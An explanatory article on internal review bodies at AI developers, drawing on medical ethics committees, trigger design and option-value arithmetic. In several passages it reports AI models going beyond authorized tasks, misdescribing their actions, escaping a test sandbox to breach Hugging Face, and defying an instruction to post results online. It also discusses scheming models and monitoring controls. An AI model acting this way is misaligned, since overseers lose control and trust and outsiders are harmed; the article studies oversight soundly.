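# Internal review of high-stakes research and deployment decisions at technology developers

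## What an internal review body is and where the idea comes from

An internal review body is a committee, board or officer that examines a step its own organisation proposes to take and either advises on it or decides whether it goes ahead. Universities and hospitals have had such bodies for decades, chiefly to protect research participants. Some technology companies, including AI developers, have since set up their own to review steps that could cause serious harm or be irreversible.

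OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went through a step of this kind in September 2026. It had planned to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, the following month. Rai (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was to go into ChatGPT and the programming tool Codex and handle more complex tasks with less human help. In internal tests, it tended to go beyond its authorized tasks without checking back, and in some tests it described its actions inaccurately. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it would hold the model back. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributed the decision to concerns that the company's own researchers had raised.

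Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain also described a trade-off, since OpenAI wants a model that stays within its authority but doesn't give up when a task gets difficult. The new model was better than earlier ones at not giving up, which was a reason to release it, and someone had to weigh that against the safety concerns.

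CBS News attributed the decision to OpenAI as a whole and named no committee or officer that took it, so its report doesn't show who in the company could have said no if others had wanted to say yes. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a description of the company's procedures from that November, partly answers this. A model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to practical work by employees, and another before public release. An internal advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" then review the company's determinations. The word "may" leaves open whether the group has to see every release and whether its view is binding.

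The proposer is the team or executive who wants to take the step under review. A review body has stop authority if it can prevent or halt the step, rather than only advise against it. An irreversible decision is one whose main effects nobody can reasonably undo. The usual example in AI is publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because the developer cannot recall the file once outsiders have copied it. Holding a model back is reversible by comparison, since the company can still release it later. The main argument for reviewing decisions beforehand is that a mistaken approval may be impossible to repair, while a mistaken refusal loses time and money, sometimes a lot of both.

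### Four functions

People use the word "review" for four jobs that call for different powers.

| Function | Question | When | Effect on the proposer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Should the step go ahead, and on what conditions? | Before the step | Whoever decides may proceed against the advice |
| Deciding | May the step go ahead? | Before the step | Without a yes, the proposer may not proceed |
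| Monitoring | Is the approved step turning out as expected? | During and after the step | An alarm, or a halt if the monitor has stop authority |
| Auditing | Did everyone, the reviewers included, follow the rules? | At intervals | Usually none on the single step; the organisation corrects its procedure |

An organisation may go years without finding out whether its review body advises or decides, because the difference shows only when people disagree. OpenAI's plan of December 2023 separated the two roles on paper. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), a technical team tested the models and wrote reports, and its recommendations went to an advisory group and to the company's leadership. The leadership made the decision, which the board of directors could veto. The technical team had no stop authority under this plan,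 and the board was the furthest removed from the tests.

The first general US rule on the subject already confused advice with decision. In 1966 the Public Health Service, the federal body that paid for much American medical research, began to require committee review of studies on human beings. Stewart (1966), in *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation*, required institutions to provide "group review and decision", surveillance of the studies and advice to investigators, which are three of the four functions. But the model agreement attached to the directive calls the committees "advisory groups" and has each institution explain how it will ensure that the committee's advice "is followed". If the committee makes the decision, there is no advice to follow. Stewart seems to have wanted committees whose decisions were binding and to have lacked a settled word for them.

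*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on military uses of AI research, argues that whether somebody holds a veto matters more than anything else, because without one responsibility is spread over so many people that none of them has both the power and the duty to stop a harmful step. In the paper's toy model, n people share responsibility equally, so each carries 1/n of it. If coordination must also succeed at every link between them, each time with probability α, the share of responsibility that anyone can enforce is α^(n−1)/n. For six people and α = 0.95, that share is about 0.13, compared with 1 under a binding veto.

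That last figure is an assumption, however. Sahoo and colleagues stipulate that a veto works perfectly, and their formula has no term for a veto holder who is timid, badly informed or owes their job to the proposer. They also chose the values of n and α rather than deriving them from data. Their analysis still supports a more modest point, that an organisation should be able to name the person or body that can block a proposal alone.

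Monitoring exists because reviewers approve a project based on what they know at the time. Stewart wanted surveillance so that institutions would catch changes in a study's plan and problems that emerged along the way. OpenAI's present-day version is much faster. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described software that monitors models as they use tools and should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert points to a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they cannot, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is stronger than monitoring that only produces reports, because unresolved doubt is enough to require a pause.

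In medicine, auditing came last. Once review committees were in place, Congress charged a national commission with finding out how to evaluate them and enforce their duties. The commission's report, in the Federal Register (1978), called committee review the primary mechanism for protecting research subjects and then examined how well the committees performed. An audit can establish that the right people met and kept a record, but their decision may still have been bad.

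### The conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when a stake in the outcome could sway a judgement they owe to someone else. Internal review creates one because the company appoints the reviewers, pays them, sets their budget, and gains when they approve. This can affect their judgement even when everyone acts in good faith. Reviewers know which answer their colleagues hope for and will work with them again on the next project, and management can usually replace the reviewers or dissolve the committee.

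Caution burdens a company immediately. After its models broke into another firm's systems in July 2026, OpenAI raised the security standards for its research environments, and Help Net Security reported that this caused significant costs and delays to OpenAI's research. The new monitoring alone increased the computing needed to run the monitored models by an estimated 20%. The benefit is harm that does not happen, mostly to people outside the company, and it does not appear in the company's accounts. Competition makes this imbalance worse. Sahoo and colleagues describe the same problem among universities, where those that turn down military money lose ground to less scrupulous rivals.

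It is harder to say how much the conflict affects decisions. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quoted the state's attorney general on an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". This is a plaintiff's allegation, not a finding. OpenAI's decision to give up a planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra points the other way, but the company was under unusual scrutiny at the time. Beaumont noted that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet the president, with companies under new pressure to answer for their models. A single refusal in those circumstances is weak evidence of what the same people would do under less scrutiny.

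Stewart's 1966 rule required reviewers with "no vested interest in the specific project", which kept investigators from approving their own work. But the reviewers were still the investigator's colleagues, at an institution that wanted the grant. The outside funder, the Public Health Service, partly offset this conflict of interest. It would not pay without an approved assurance of review, and its staff could still recommend turning down an application if the hazards were grave. A company that pays for its research out of revenue and investors' money has no funder in that position unless a law or a contract creates one.

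### How prior review arose in medicine

For most of the history of medical research, investigators decided alone whether to run an experiment. The Nuremberg Code, ten principles in the 1947 verdict on German doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, made the subject's consent essential but still left whoever ran the experiment responsible for checking it. Schneider (2005), in *The Establishment of Institutional Review Boards in the U.S. Background History*, calls the code very naive about enforcement.

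An early exception was the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health, a 550-bed US government research hospital that opened in 1953. A committee there reviewed every study on healthy volunteers before the study began, according to *Clinical Bioethics at NIH*, whose author sat in on its meetings in the 1960s. The committee reviewed studies on patients only if they were referred to it because they carried significant risk or departed widely from ordinary practice. Stark's *Behind Closed Doors* traces the first ethics review board to this committee and follows the spread of such boards to other institutions from 1966.

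Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesiology at Harvard, made the conduct of researchers a public matter. In the spring of 1965 he described 18 studies he considered unethical to journalists in Michigan, and said that ethical breaches seemed almost universal. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler recount in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research* that some colleagues attacked him for raising this in public, and that the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected a longer version. *The New England Journal of Medicine* published the article in June 1966 with 22 examples, including trials of new drugs on patients who had plainly not consented.

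The Public Health Service issued its requirement for review committees on 8 February 1966, four months before Beecher's article appeared, so the article could not have prompted it. Schneider credits Beecher's 1965 talk and regards the policy as a direct result of his exposé. Stewart, however, wrote of several years of study by the Service's staff and advisers. Both may be right, if the talk sped up work that had already begun. Beecher himself did not advocate committees. Harkness and colleagues explain that he thought an informed, conscientious and compassionate investigator protected subjects better than formal rules could.

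The Tuskegee study made that position very hard to hold. From 1932 the Public Health Service observed hundreds of poor Black men in rural Alabama to follow the course of untreated syphilis. The researchers did not tell the men about their disease, and Schneider writes that when other doctors diagnosed it, the researchers sometimes intervened to prevent treatment. The study continued long after penicillin had become available, until a newspaper exposed it in 1972. Up to 28 men died for lack of treatment, according to *Behind Closed Doors*, a review of Stark's book in Books & Culture. The Public Health Service had demanded independent review from universities in 1966, but its rule applied to institutions that took its grants, and its own study ran for six more years.

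Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which required committee review of federally funded research on human beings. These committees are called institutional review boards (IRBs), and research within their remit may not start without their approval. Other bodies developed alongside IRBs. A hospital ethics committee mostly advises clinicians, patients and families on hard decisions about treatment. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) is an independent group that sees the interim results of a clinical trial and can recommend stopping it. An institutional biosafety committee examines laboratory work with genetically modified or dangerous organisms.

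### What carries over to technology developers

A developer can adopt much of this with little change. It can review a step before committing money and reputation to it, choose reviewers from outside the project, and keep a written record. It can also seek reviewers with more than technical knowledge. Stewart already asked for competence beyond the scientific, and by Schneider's account the committees began including non-scientists in 1969.

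The model's record in medicine is less certain than its admirers suggest. Sahoo and colleagues write that IRBs have demonstrably reduced harm, but their evidence is a comparison of today's research with Tuskegee and the Nazi experiments. They cite no study that separates the committees' effect from that of other changes, such as those in consent law and press attention. They also concede that IRBs vary in quality and that an institution's culture can undermine a board's formal authority.

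The larger difference is whom the review protects. An IRB deals with identified people. Investigators can explain the risks to them, and they can refuse or withdraw. Sahoo and colleagues point out that IRBs have no authority over harm to people outside a study or over what others later do with the published results. Those are the main worries when a developer releases an AI model. Most of the people a release might harm will never have used the model, and nobody can ask them for consent, so a review body has to judge the risk on their behalf.

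An AI model can harm outsiders even before its release. CBS News reported that in July 2026, two OpenAI models under test escaped from an isolated environment, reached the internet and breached Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had no part in the test. A reviewer who asked the classic research ethics question, what the risks to human subjects were, could have answered that the test had no human subjects.

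When a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) finds that a drug is hurting patients, the investigators can end the trial so that nobody else receives the drug. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can likewise switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's weights, monitoring can still detect harm, but the developer can do very little to stop people from using the model.

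## Deciding which decisions must be reviewed

A developer makes many more decisions than a committee can examine, so someone has to decide in advance which ones the committee will review. Developers usually do this with triggers, which are written conditions that require the proposer to seek review before going ahead. They often add tiers, so that more dangerous steps get stricter review. Even a committee with full authority to stop work cannot stop a step it is never shown, but having to review everything would leave it little time for the cases that matter.

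### What can set off a review

| Trigger | What starts the review | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Tests suggest that the model could do, or help someone do, severe harm | The tests may miss what the model can do |
| Scale of training | A planned training run exceeds a set amount of computing | Computing measures size, not danger |
| New access | The model gains tools, a network connection or the ability to run code | Staff can add access in small steps |
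| Internal deployment | Employees start to use the model for real work | Research shades into use |
| Publication of weights | Outsiders will be able to download the model | A review after this point is useless |
| Experiment on users | The company varies what users see to study their reactions | Product teams run such tests routinely |
| Removal of a safeguard | Staff switch off a filter, a monitor or the model's trained refusals | Testers often have good reason to do so |

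Capability thresholds are the most common criterion in published policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve developers and found such thresholds in nine. A threshold describes something a model might be able to do, such as giving a novice real help in making a known biological weapon, and the developer tests how close the model is to it. The threshold a model reaches determines when safeguards must be ready. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model at the "High" level needs safeguards before deployment, and one at the "Critical" level also needs them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for measurable tiers, including at least one the model has not yet reached, so developers that follow it must define what would count as more dangerous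 before they have such a model.

The advantage of training scale over any test is that the developer knows it before the run begins. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets its duties under Californian and European law, depends on computing thresholds in those laws, but the company's own Preparedness Framework does not. A computing threshold is easy to check, but it cannot distinguish a harmless large model from a dangerous one, so it works better as a reason to start testing than as a measure of risk.

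The same model can pose different risks depending on what it can access. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused model use in its research clusters for every job that could run code or reach the internet through tools. Staff then assessed each job before letting it resume, Help Net Security reported. OpenAI's new monitoring rule takes both access and capability into account, covering training and evaluations that involve tools for models at least as capable as its Sol model.

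Internal deployment can be risky even though no customer is involved. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI employees can give a model access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Companies also give their internal models unusually sensitive work, especially AI research. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on governing internal use, warns that a company might unknowingly give this research to a "scheming" model, one that covertly pursues its own goals.

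In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a milder failure that had led it to pause limited internal use of an unreleased model. The model had ignored an instruction to keep its benchmark results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that there were new kinds of failure its existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. A review that relied on those tests would also have missed these failures. This is a good reason to require two reviews of internal use, one before a small trial and another before the whole company gets the model.

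### Fixed triggers and case-by-case judgement

With a fixed trigger, the proposer can plan for review in advance, and nobody has to persuade a colleague with a launch date that the step is serious enough to need it. Sahoo and colleagues similarly want vetoes to be "narrowly triggered by predefined thresholds" so that they don't become arbitrary refusals. But one of their thresholds is "credible military integration", which still requires someone to judge what is credible.

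Fixed triggers also go out of date. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, and much of the document dated from 2023. Some risks may have no good threshold. OpenAI describes its approach to harmful manipulation, such as election interference, as exploratory, and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

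Case-by-case judgement handles new situations better, but it lets people who may not want a review decide whether one is needed. OpenAI combines the two methods by setting test scores in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a new tier, then making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI also writes that it has treated a threshold as crossed when it could not rule this out. That is sensible because a single round of tests shows the least a model can do, and users may later get it to do more.

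Holistic judgement lets staff send an unusual model to review, but its weakness is that it also lets them conclude that a model with an alarming score hasn't reached the tier. A safer rule would let staff use judgement to add cases but never to remove them. If a fixed trigger catches something trivial, the decision to close the case would belong to the review body, which can do so in a few minutes.

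### Who may send a case to review

Letting proposers refer their own projects for review is the simplest arrangement but also the least reliable. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) observes that research grant applicants have little incentive to mention negative impacts, because funders' criteria tend to cover only benefits.

According to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, applicants to Horizon 2020, a European Union research funding programme, filled in a checklist of ethical issues, but those who left it blank could still face questions. At the European Research Council, one of the programme's funding bodies, staff looked through proposals that raised no immediate issue and decided whether they needed full screening. Two or more outside experts did the screening, and serious cases went on to a deeper assessment.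 In the programme's Marie Skłodowska-Curie grants, most proposals in line for funding went to the experts automatically.

AI conferences let outside reviewers flag a paper for ethical scrutiny. *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026) reports that the organisers of one large conference, ICLR, screened 190 flagged papers in 2023. Another, NeurIPS, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and attached conditions to several more. The research is finished by the time a paper is reviewed, so flagging it can affect publication but cannot prevent the experiment.

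OpenAI lists automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators and the press as sources of reports about safety incidents, but these reports come after something may have gone wrong. For reviewing a decision before it is carried out, the most valuable additional source is probably an employee outside the project who can refer the decision for review without a manager's permission. Such employees may know the system well and have less to gain from its launch.

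### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) sets out an economic case for caution about irreversible decisions. It considers whether to develop a piece of wilderness whose value is uncertain. The owner can preserve the land now and still build later, but cannot restore it after building. If the owner may learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it for now has an extra value that an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out. This holds even if the owner does not dislike risk.

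Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It depends on uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn.

The same reasoning applies to the release of a model. Suppose that a release is worth 100, that the model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and that the flaw would cost 1,000. On average, releasing now yields:

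100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 50

Now suppose the developer waits for a test. The delay reduces the benefit to 85, and the test catches 80% of flaws and raises no false alarms. In 4% of cases the test finds a flaw and the developer doesn't release. In the other 96% it releases, and in 1% of all cases it releases a model whose flaw the test has missed. Waiting therefore yields:

0.96 × 85 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 71.6

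Waiting is better by 21.6. But if the developer can withdraw the model quickly and so limit the loss to 100, releasing now yields 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95 and waiting yields 0.96 × 85 − 0.01 × 100 = 80.6. Releasing now is then better by 14.4, although the model, the flaw and the test are the same. A trigger based only on the likelihood of a flaw would treat the two cases alike.

Delay is worthwhile here only if the developer learns something from it. A developer that waits and learns nothing gets 85 − 50 = 35, which is worse than releasing at once. The test adds 36.6 to that. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) distinguishes the value of learning once one has decided to hold back (36.6 here) from the net value of holding back (21.6 here). If a proposer asks what the company will learn during a delay, reviewers should be able to answer.

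The example counts the benefit of every release, including flawed ones. This assumption matters little, because the first pair of figures would become 45 and 70.75 if flawed releases brought no benefit. The example also assumes that the developer abandons a model when the test finds a flaw. Waiting would be more attractive if the developer could repair the model and release it later, and less attractive if the test produced false alarms.

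A more important assumption is that the decision-maker counts the whole loss. Suppose that nine-tenths of the 1,000 falls on outsiders and the company counts only its own share. It then calculates with a loss of 100 and releases now. The conflict of interest can thus lead a company to treat an irreversible harm as if it were small and reversible, even if its arithmetic is correct.

In practice nobody knows that the chance of a flaw is 5%. If the chance is p, releasing now yields 100 − 1,000p and waiting yields 85 − 268p, so waiting is better whenever p exceeds about 2%. Reviewers then only have to judge whether the chance is above or below 2%, which is easier than naming a figure. If they can't judge that, they can compare the two possible mistakes. Waiting when the true chance is 1% gives a result about 8 worse than releasing, while releasing when it is 10% gives a result about 58 worse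 than waiting. If the loss from a flaw is only 100, waiting is worse whatever the chance of a flaw.

The same reasoning favors releasing the model once it has passed the test, rather than delaying indefinitely, because the chance of a remaining flaw is then about 1%. Releasing would yield about 75. Delaying again for an equally good, independent test would yield about 67, assuming the second delay loses as much as the first.

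The quality of the test is a harder problem. With a 5% chance of a flaw, waiting is worthwhile only if the test catches at least a third of flaws, and nobody can be sure it will do so for kinds of failure not yet seen. OpenAI learned of its long-running model's failures by letting some employees use it, and more of its earlier testing would not have replaced that use. A developer can often make a release easier to reverse by first offering the model to a few users from its own servers. If it plans to publish the weights, it can do so after observing that smaller release.

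The figures also support early review. Testing may delay the release less if it starts during development and overlaps with other work. If the loss from delay is 5 instead of 15, waiting is worthwhile once the probability of a flaw reaches about 0.7%. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* also uses irreversibility in choosing triggers, since one of its criteria for tracking a capability is that the harm would be "instantaneous or irremediable".

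### The effects that IRBs leave out

A developer that borrowed its review triggers from medical research would miss many of the harms discussed so far. Under 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), the US regulation on the approval of human research, IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks they consider, so they have no say over what others later do with published results.

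The regulation does not explain the exclusion, but there are possible reasons for it. Long-range effects are hard to predict, and board members chosen to protect participants have no special skill at predicting them. A board that could refuse a study because of its possible influence on society might also suppress politically unwelcome questions. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, interviewed scientists about a review of social effects at Stanford University, and some still worried that concern over possible harms would keep people from examining important questions. One engineer argued that ethical concerns about an outcome make research into it more important.

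The objection to the exclusion is that it rules out foreseeable harms as well as speculative ones. The exclusion is also lopsided, because the same paragraph lets a board count the importance of the knowledge as a benefit. The consequences for AI are large. Bernstein and colleagues explain that many IRBs decline to review AI research that involves no human subjects, since its subject is an algorithm. A wider remit is possible, as Microsoft's research division has run a broader ethics review since 2013, but Bernstein and colleagues describe this broader view as rare.

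### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford created the Ethics and Society Review, a panel separate from its IRB, to look at risks to society, to groups within it and to the world. Most AI research at the university didn't need IRB approval, so the panel's founders tied the review to funding, which researchers also had to request. A large AI institute at the university agreed not to release its grants until researchers had completed the review.

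Applicants add a statement to their proposal, usually a page or more, that names the main risks and explains how the research design will address them. This explanation became a requirement after early applicants named risks and then argued that they were unlikely. The institute judges scientific merit first and forwards only the proposals it wants to fund. At least two professors, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, read each proposal and score their concern from 1 to 5. The panel discusses the most worrying proposals and either clears a project or asks for changes. It can delay funding while discussions continue and can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

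One project planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would displace teachers, whose data would train them, and whether a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to designs that assume a teacher is in the room and to tests with diverse groups of students. Another team was working on non-invasive ways to sense stress at work. In its first statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers might misuse the technology but promised only to take privacy seriously. After two rounds of review, it agreed to explain its privacy protections in every paper from the project, though this would do little to stop misuse by an employer who doesn't read the papers.

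In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals. It sent back all six large ones and 10 of the 35 small ones, and in the end supported every proposal. On 26 of the small projects it raised a risk that the researchers had not mentioned. Lead researchers from 23 of these projects answered a survey, and 58% said the review had influenced their design. All were willing to go through it again, although 37% of those the panel had not asked for changes would do so only if required. But in interviews, only four of 16 researchers could name a concrete change. One said that the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected, so even a review tied to funding can come too late.

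These results show that the panel widened the range of risks under discussion, but not that it prevented harm. The researchers reported on themselves, there was no comparison group, and a few had chosen the grant programme because of the review. The panel never recommended refusal in its first year, although at least one member had wanted to veto several projects, so there is no evidence yet of how it would fare against a determined proposer.

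A company could copy the practice of tying review to resources more easily than the panel's academic way of working. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that firms use resources such as staff positions. For an AI developer, the obvious equivalent is computing time, since every large training run needs it and someone already has to allocate it.

### How a step escapes its trigger

A proposer who wants to avoid review can change how they describe the work without changing the work itself. Published accounts of AI developers doing this deliberately are hard to find, so the examples of splitting and renaming here are invented.

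When a threshold applies to each step separately, a team can avoid it by splitting a decision into smaller steps. Suppose a developer requires a test only when the chance of a serious flaw exceeds 2%, the break-even point in the earlier calculation. A team divides its launch into ten extensions of access, each with an independent 0.5% chance of causing the full loss. No extension requires a test, but the chance that at least one causes the loss is about 4.9%. Teams can also do this without meaning to avoid tests, because engineers normally add one tool at a time. The remedy is to compare the threshold with the combined risk of all steps that share a model or a purpose.

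If only a "release" needs review, a team can avoid review by offering the same model to thousands of outsiders as a "research preview". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers models that the company has deployed externally but covers internal deployment only in some cases, so how a use is classified can decide which rules apply. Teams have less to gain from relabeling a decision when review depends on who can use the model and what the model can access, rather than on the decision's category.

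Calling something a test is the most tempting of these ways to avoid review, because the description is often true. In the July incident, OpenAI really was testing models without their usual guardrails, and Hugging Face was still harmed. In Transformer, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared the incident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were never passengers. An exemption for tests would have excused this case from review even though two triggers applied, the removal of a safeguard and dangerous capability.

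OpenAI has since introduced a control that applies regardless of what a job is called. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes this control, named Control Room, which requires researchers to link every job that runs a model as an agent to an approved safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Each time a job requests output from the model, the software checks whether the job is still authorised, and it refuses all requests if Control Room is down. This works well against renaming and the excuse that something is only a test, but less well against splitting, since ten jobs can each have an approved safety case while nobody has examined what they do together.

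## How ethics committees review high-risk and irreversible interventions

The outcome of a review depends partly on who votes, what they must establish, and what they can do if the approved step goes wrong. US research law sets these procedures for ordinary studies. Large drug trials usually also have a group that monitors results as they come in, and a few irreversible treatments need the agreement of several people, starting with the patient.

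### How a study gets approved

Suppose a cardiologist at an American university hospital wants to test a new drug on people who have had a heart attack, and a federal agency will pay for the study. She writes a protocol describing whom the study will enrol and what the researchers will do to them. She can't begin until the hospital has certified to the agency that an institutional review board (IRB) has approved the protocol. The *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), a working copy of regulations from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), gives the rules for that approval in sections 46.107 to 46.113.

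An institutional review board (IRB) needs at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must be mainly a scientist, at least one must work mainly outside science, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, either directly or through close family. Members with a conflicting interest in a study must recuse themselves from its review, though they may still answer the board's questions. If no member has the expertise to assess a study, the board can invite an outside expert, who doesn't get a vote. HHS's *Inadequate IRB Records* describes one case in which the department found that the members at a board's meetings lacked the background to review the research in front of them.

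The full board can meet when a majority of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist, and a study passes if a majority of those present vote for it. An abstention therefore has the same effect as a vote against. On a board of the minimum size, three members can hold a meeting and two of them can approve a study. The outside member doesn't have to attend. A technology company that copied these rules could hold a valid meeting with only its own employees, so it would do better to require the outside member to attend.

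Before approving the study, the board must find that it meets several conditions. The researchers must keep risks to the subjects as low as a sound design allows, and those risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits to the subjects and the importance of the knowledge. The choice of subjects must be equitable. The researchers must obtain and document informed consent from each subject, or from someone legally authorized to consent for them, unless the rules allow a waiver. Where appropriate, the protocol must also provide for safety monitoring and privacy, and people vulnerable to pressure, such as prisoners, must have extra safeguards. Because the study must meet all the conditions, great scientific value can justify more risk but can't make up for a misleading consent form.

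The board can approve the protocol, refuse it, or require changes first. Here it might ask for a lower starting dose, a plainer consent form and an independent group to watch the results. If it refuses, it must give the cardiologist its reasons in writing and let her respond, but it doesn't have to give reasons for an approval. The minutes must record the votes, the grounds for any refusal or required change, and a summary of disputed points. A study that nobody disputes can therefore pass without a record of why the board found it acceptable, which is odd because approval is the decision that exposes people to risk.

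Ethics committees can use a quicker review for listed kinds of minimal-risk research and for minor changes to approved studies. The chair or an experienced member can approve these alone, but only the full board can refuse them. This process would be a poor model for reviewing a dangerous step, because it makes approval easier than refusal.

After approval, the IRB reviews a study like this one at least once a year, and more often if the risk warrants it, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. If the cardiologist wants to change the protocol, she needs approval first, unless the change removes an immediate danger to a subject. The board may send someone to observe how she obtains consent. It can suspend or end the study if she departs from its requirements or if the study is associated with unexpected serious harm to subjects. It must then promptly report its reasons to her,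 to the hospital's officials and to the head of the federal agency, so the hospital can't easily keep a suspension secret.

### The one-way override

Under Section 46.112, the hospital's officials may block a study that the board has approved, perhaps because of its cost, but they may not approve one that the board has refused. *Review by institution*, a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule in the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), uses nearly the same wording for the drug and medical device trials that the agency regulates.

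A study therefore needs approval from both the board and the officials. Suppose, for illustration, that the board would approve 20% of harmful studies, the officials would approve 50%, and their mistakes are independent. Under the one-way override, 10% of harmful studies would get through. If the officials could also approve studies the board had rejected, only their judgement would count and 50% would get through.

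Requiring both approvals also stops more good studies. If the board wrongly refuses 10% of good studies and the officials 5%, together they stop 14.5%, compared with 5% if the officials could overrule the board. This is usually acceptable, since researchers can revise and resubmit a refused study. The assumption that the two make mistakes independently is less reliable. Officials who know that the board has approved a study may approve it without examining it closely, in which case their check adds almost no protection.

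A hospital board's refusal can be bypassed from outside the hospital if the head of a federal agency waives the rules for particular research and other procedures consistent with the same ethical principles replace them. The agency must normally publish a notice in advance justifying the waiver. Inside the hospital, the weak point is the board's membership. Under HHS's rules, officials can't overrule the board, but the sections on membership and procedure don't specify who appoints the members or protect them from dismissal.

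### Watching the results of a trial

An annual review would be far too slow if the cardiologist's drug were killing people, and she might not notice the pattern herself. In a blinded trial, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Blinding keeps their expectations from influencing the results, but it also hides a run of deaths in one group. A data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) therefore reviews the unblinded data, which the investigators can't see.

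Such a board typically has three to nine outside experts, including doctors, one or two statisticians and an ethicist, and meets once or twice a year, according to *Interim Monitoring* (2023), a set of University of Washington lectures on trial statistics. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) wrote that, in the FDA's view, the board is generally the only group with access to unblinded results on both safety and efficacy during the trial. It matters most that the sponsor, the company or agency responsible for the trial, doesn't have this access, because a sponsor that saw disappointing results halfway through could change the trial to favor its drug.

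A charter sets out how the board works. Advarra, a company that sells services to sponsors, lists the usual contents in *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document* (2026): membership, meeting frequency, quorum, report format, and standard wording for whether the trial may continue, continue with changes, or stop.

A DSMB sees a trial's unblinded results but can only make recommendations to the sponsor, although according to the University of Washington lectures, sponsors almost always accept them. In American practice, the formal power to halt a study belongs to the IRB, which normally doesn't see those results. The law seldom requires a DSMB. Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) identifies only one FDA requirement, which applies to emergency research on patients who cannot consent. The FDA gives fuller advice in *Use of Data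 Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), which is non-binding and was still a draft in July 2026.

### Stopping limits

Sponsors probably find a recommendation to stop a trial easier to accept when everyone agreed beforehand on what would justify one. Statisticians set this limit as a z score, which is the difference between the two groups divided by its standard error, a measure of how much such differences vary by chance. If a board analyses the results only once, at the end, the usual limit for declaring a benefit is a z score of 1.96, which a useless drug would exceed by chance in 2.5% of trials.

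A board that checks the data repeatedly and stops the trial the first time z passes 1.96 is more likely to act on a chance result than one that checks once. The University of Washington lectures give error rates for a board that would stop for either an apparent benefit or an apparent harm. If the drug does nothing, 5% of trials produce a false finding with one look, 14.2% with five equally spaced looks, and 24.8% with 20.

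The O'Brien–Fleming method keeps the overall error rate fixed by demanding far stronger evidence at the start. At look number i, the limit is a/√i, where a depends on the planned number of looks. For five looks a is 4.562, which gives these limits for declaring a benefit:

| Look | Share of planned data | Limit for z | Chance of reaching it at that look if the drug does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
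| 1 | 20% | 4.56 | 0.0000025 |
| 2 | 40% | 3.23 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.63 | 0.0042 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.28 | 0.0113 |
| 5 | 100% | 2.04 | 0.0207 |

Multiplying a z score by the square root of the share of data collected gives the drug's lead so far, measured on the scale of the final analysis. The lead required at the first look is 4.56 × √0.2 = 2.04, and it is the same at every later look. A drug can therefore be declared effective early only if it already has the full lead it would need at the end.

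There are practical reasons for caution too. Early in a trial, staff may not yet understand the protocol. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate a drug's benefit, because a trial is most likely to stop when the estimated benefit happens to be high.

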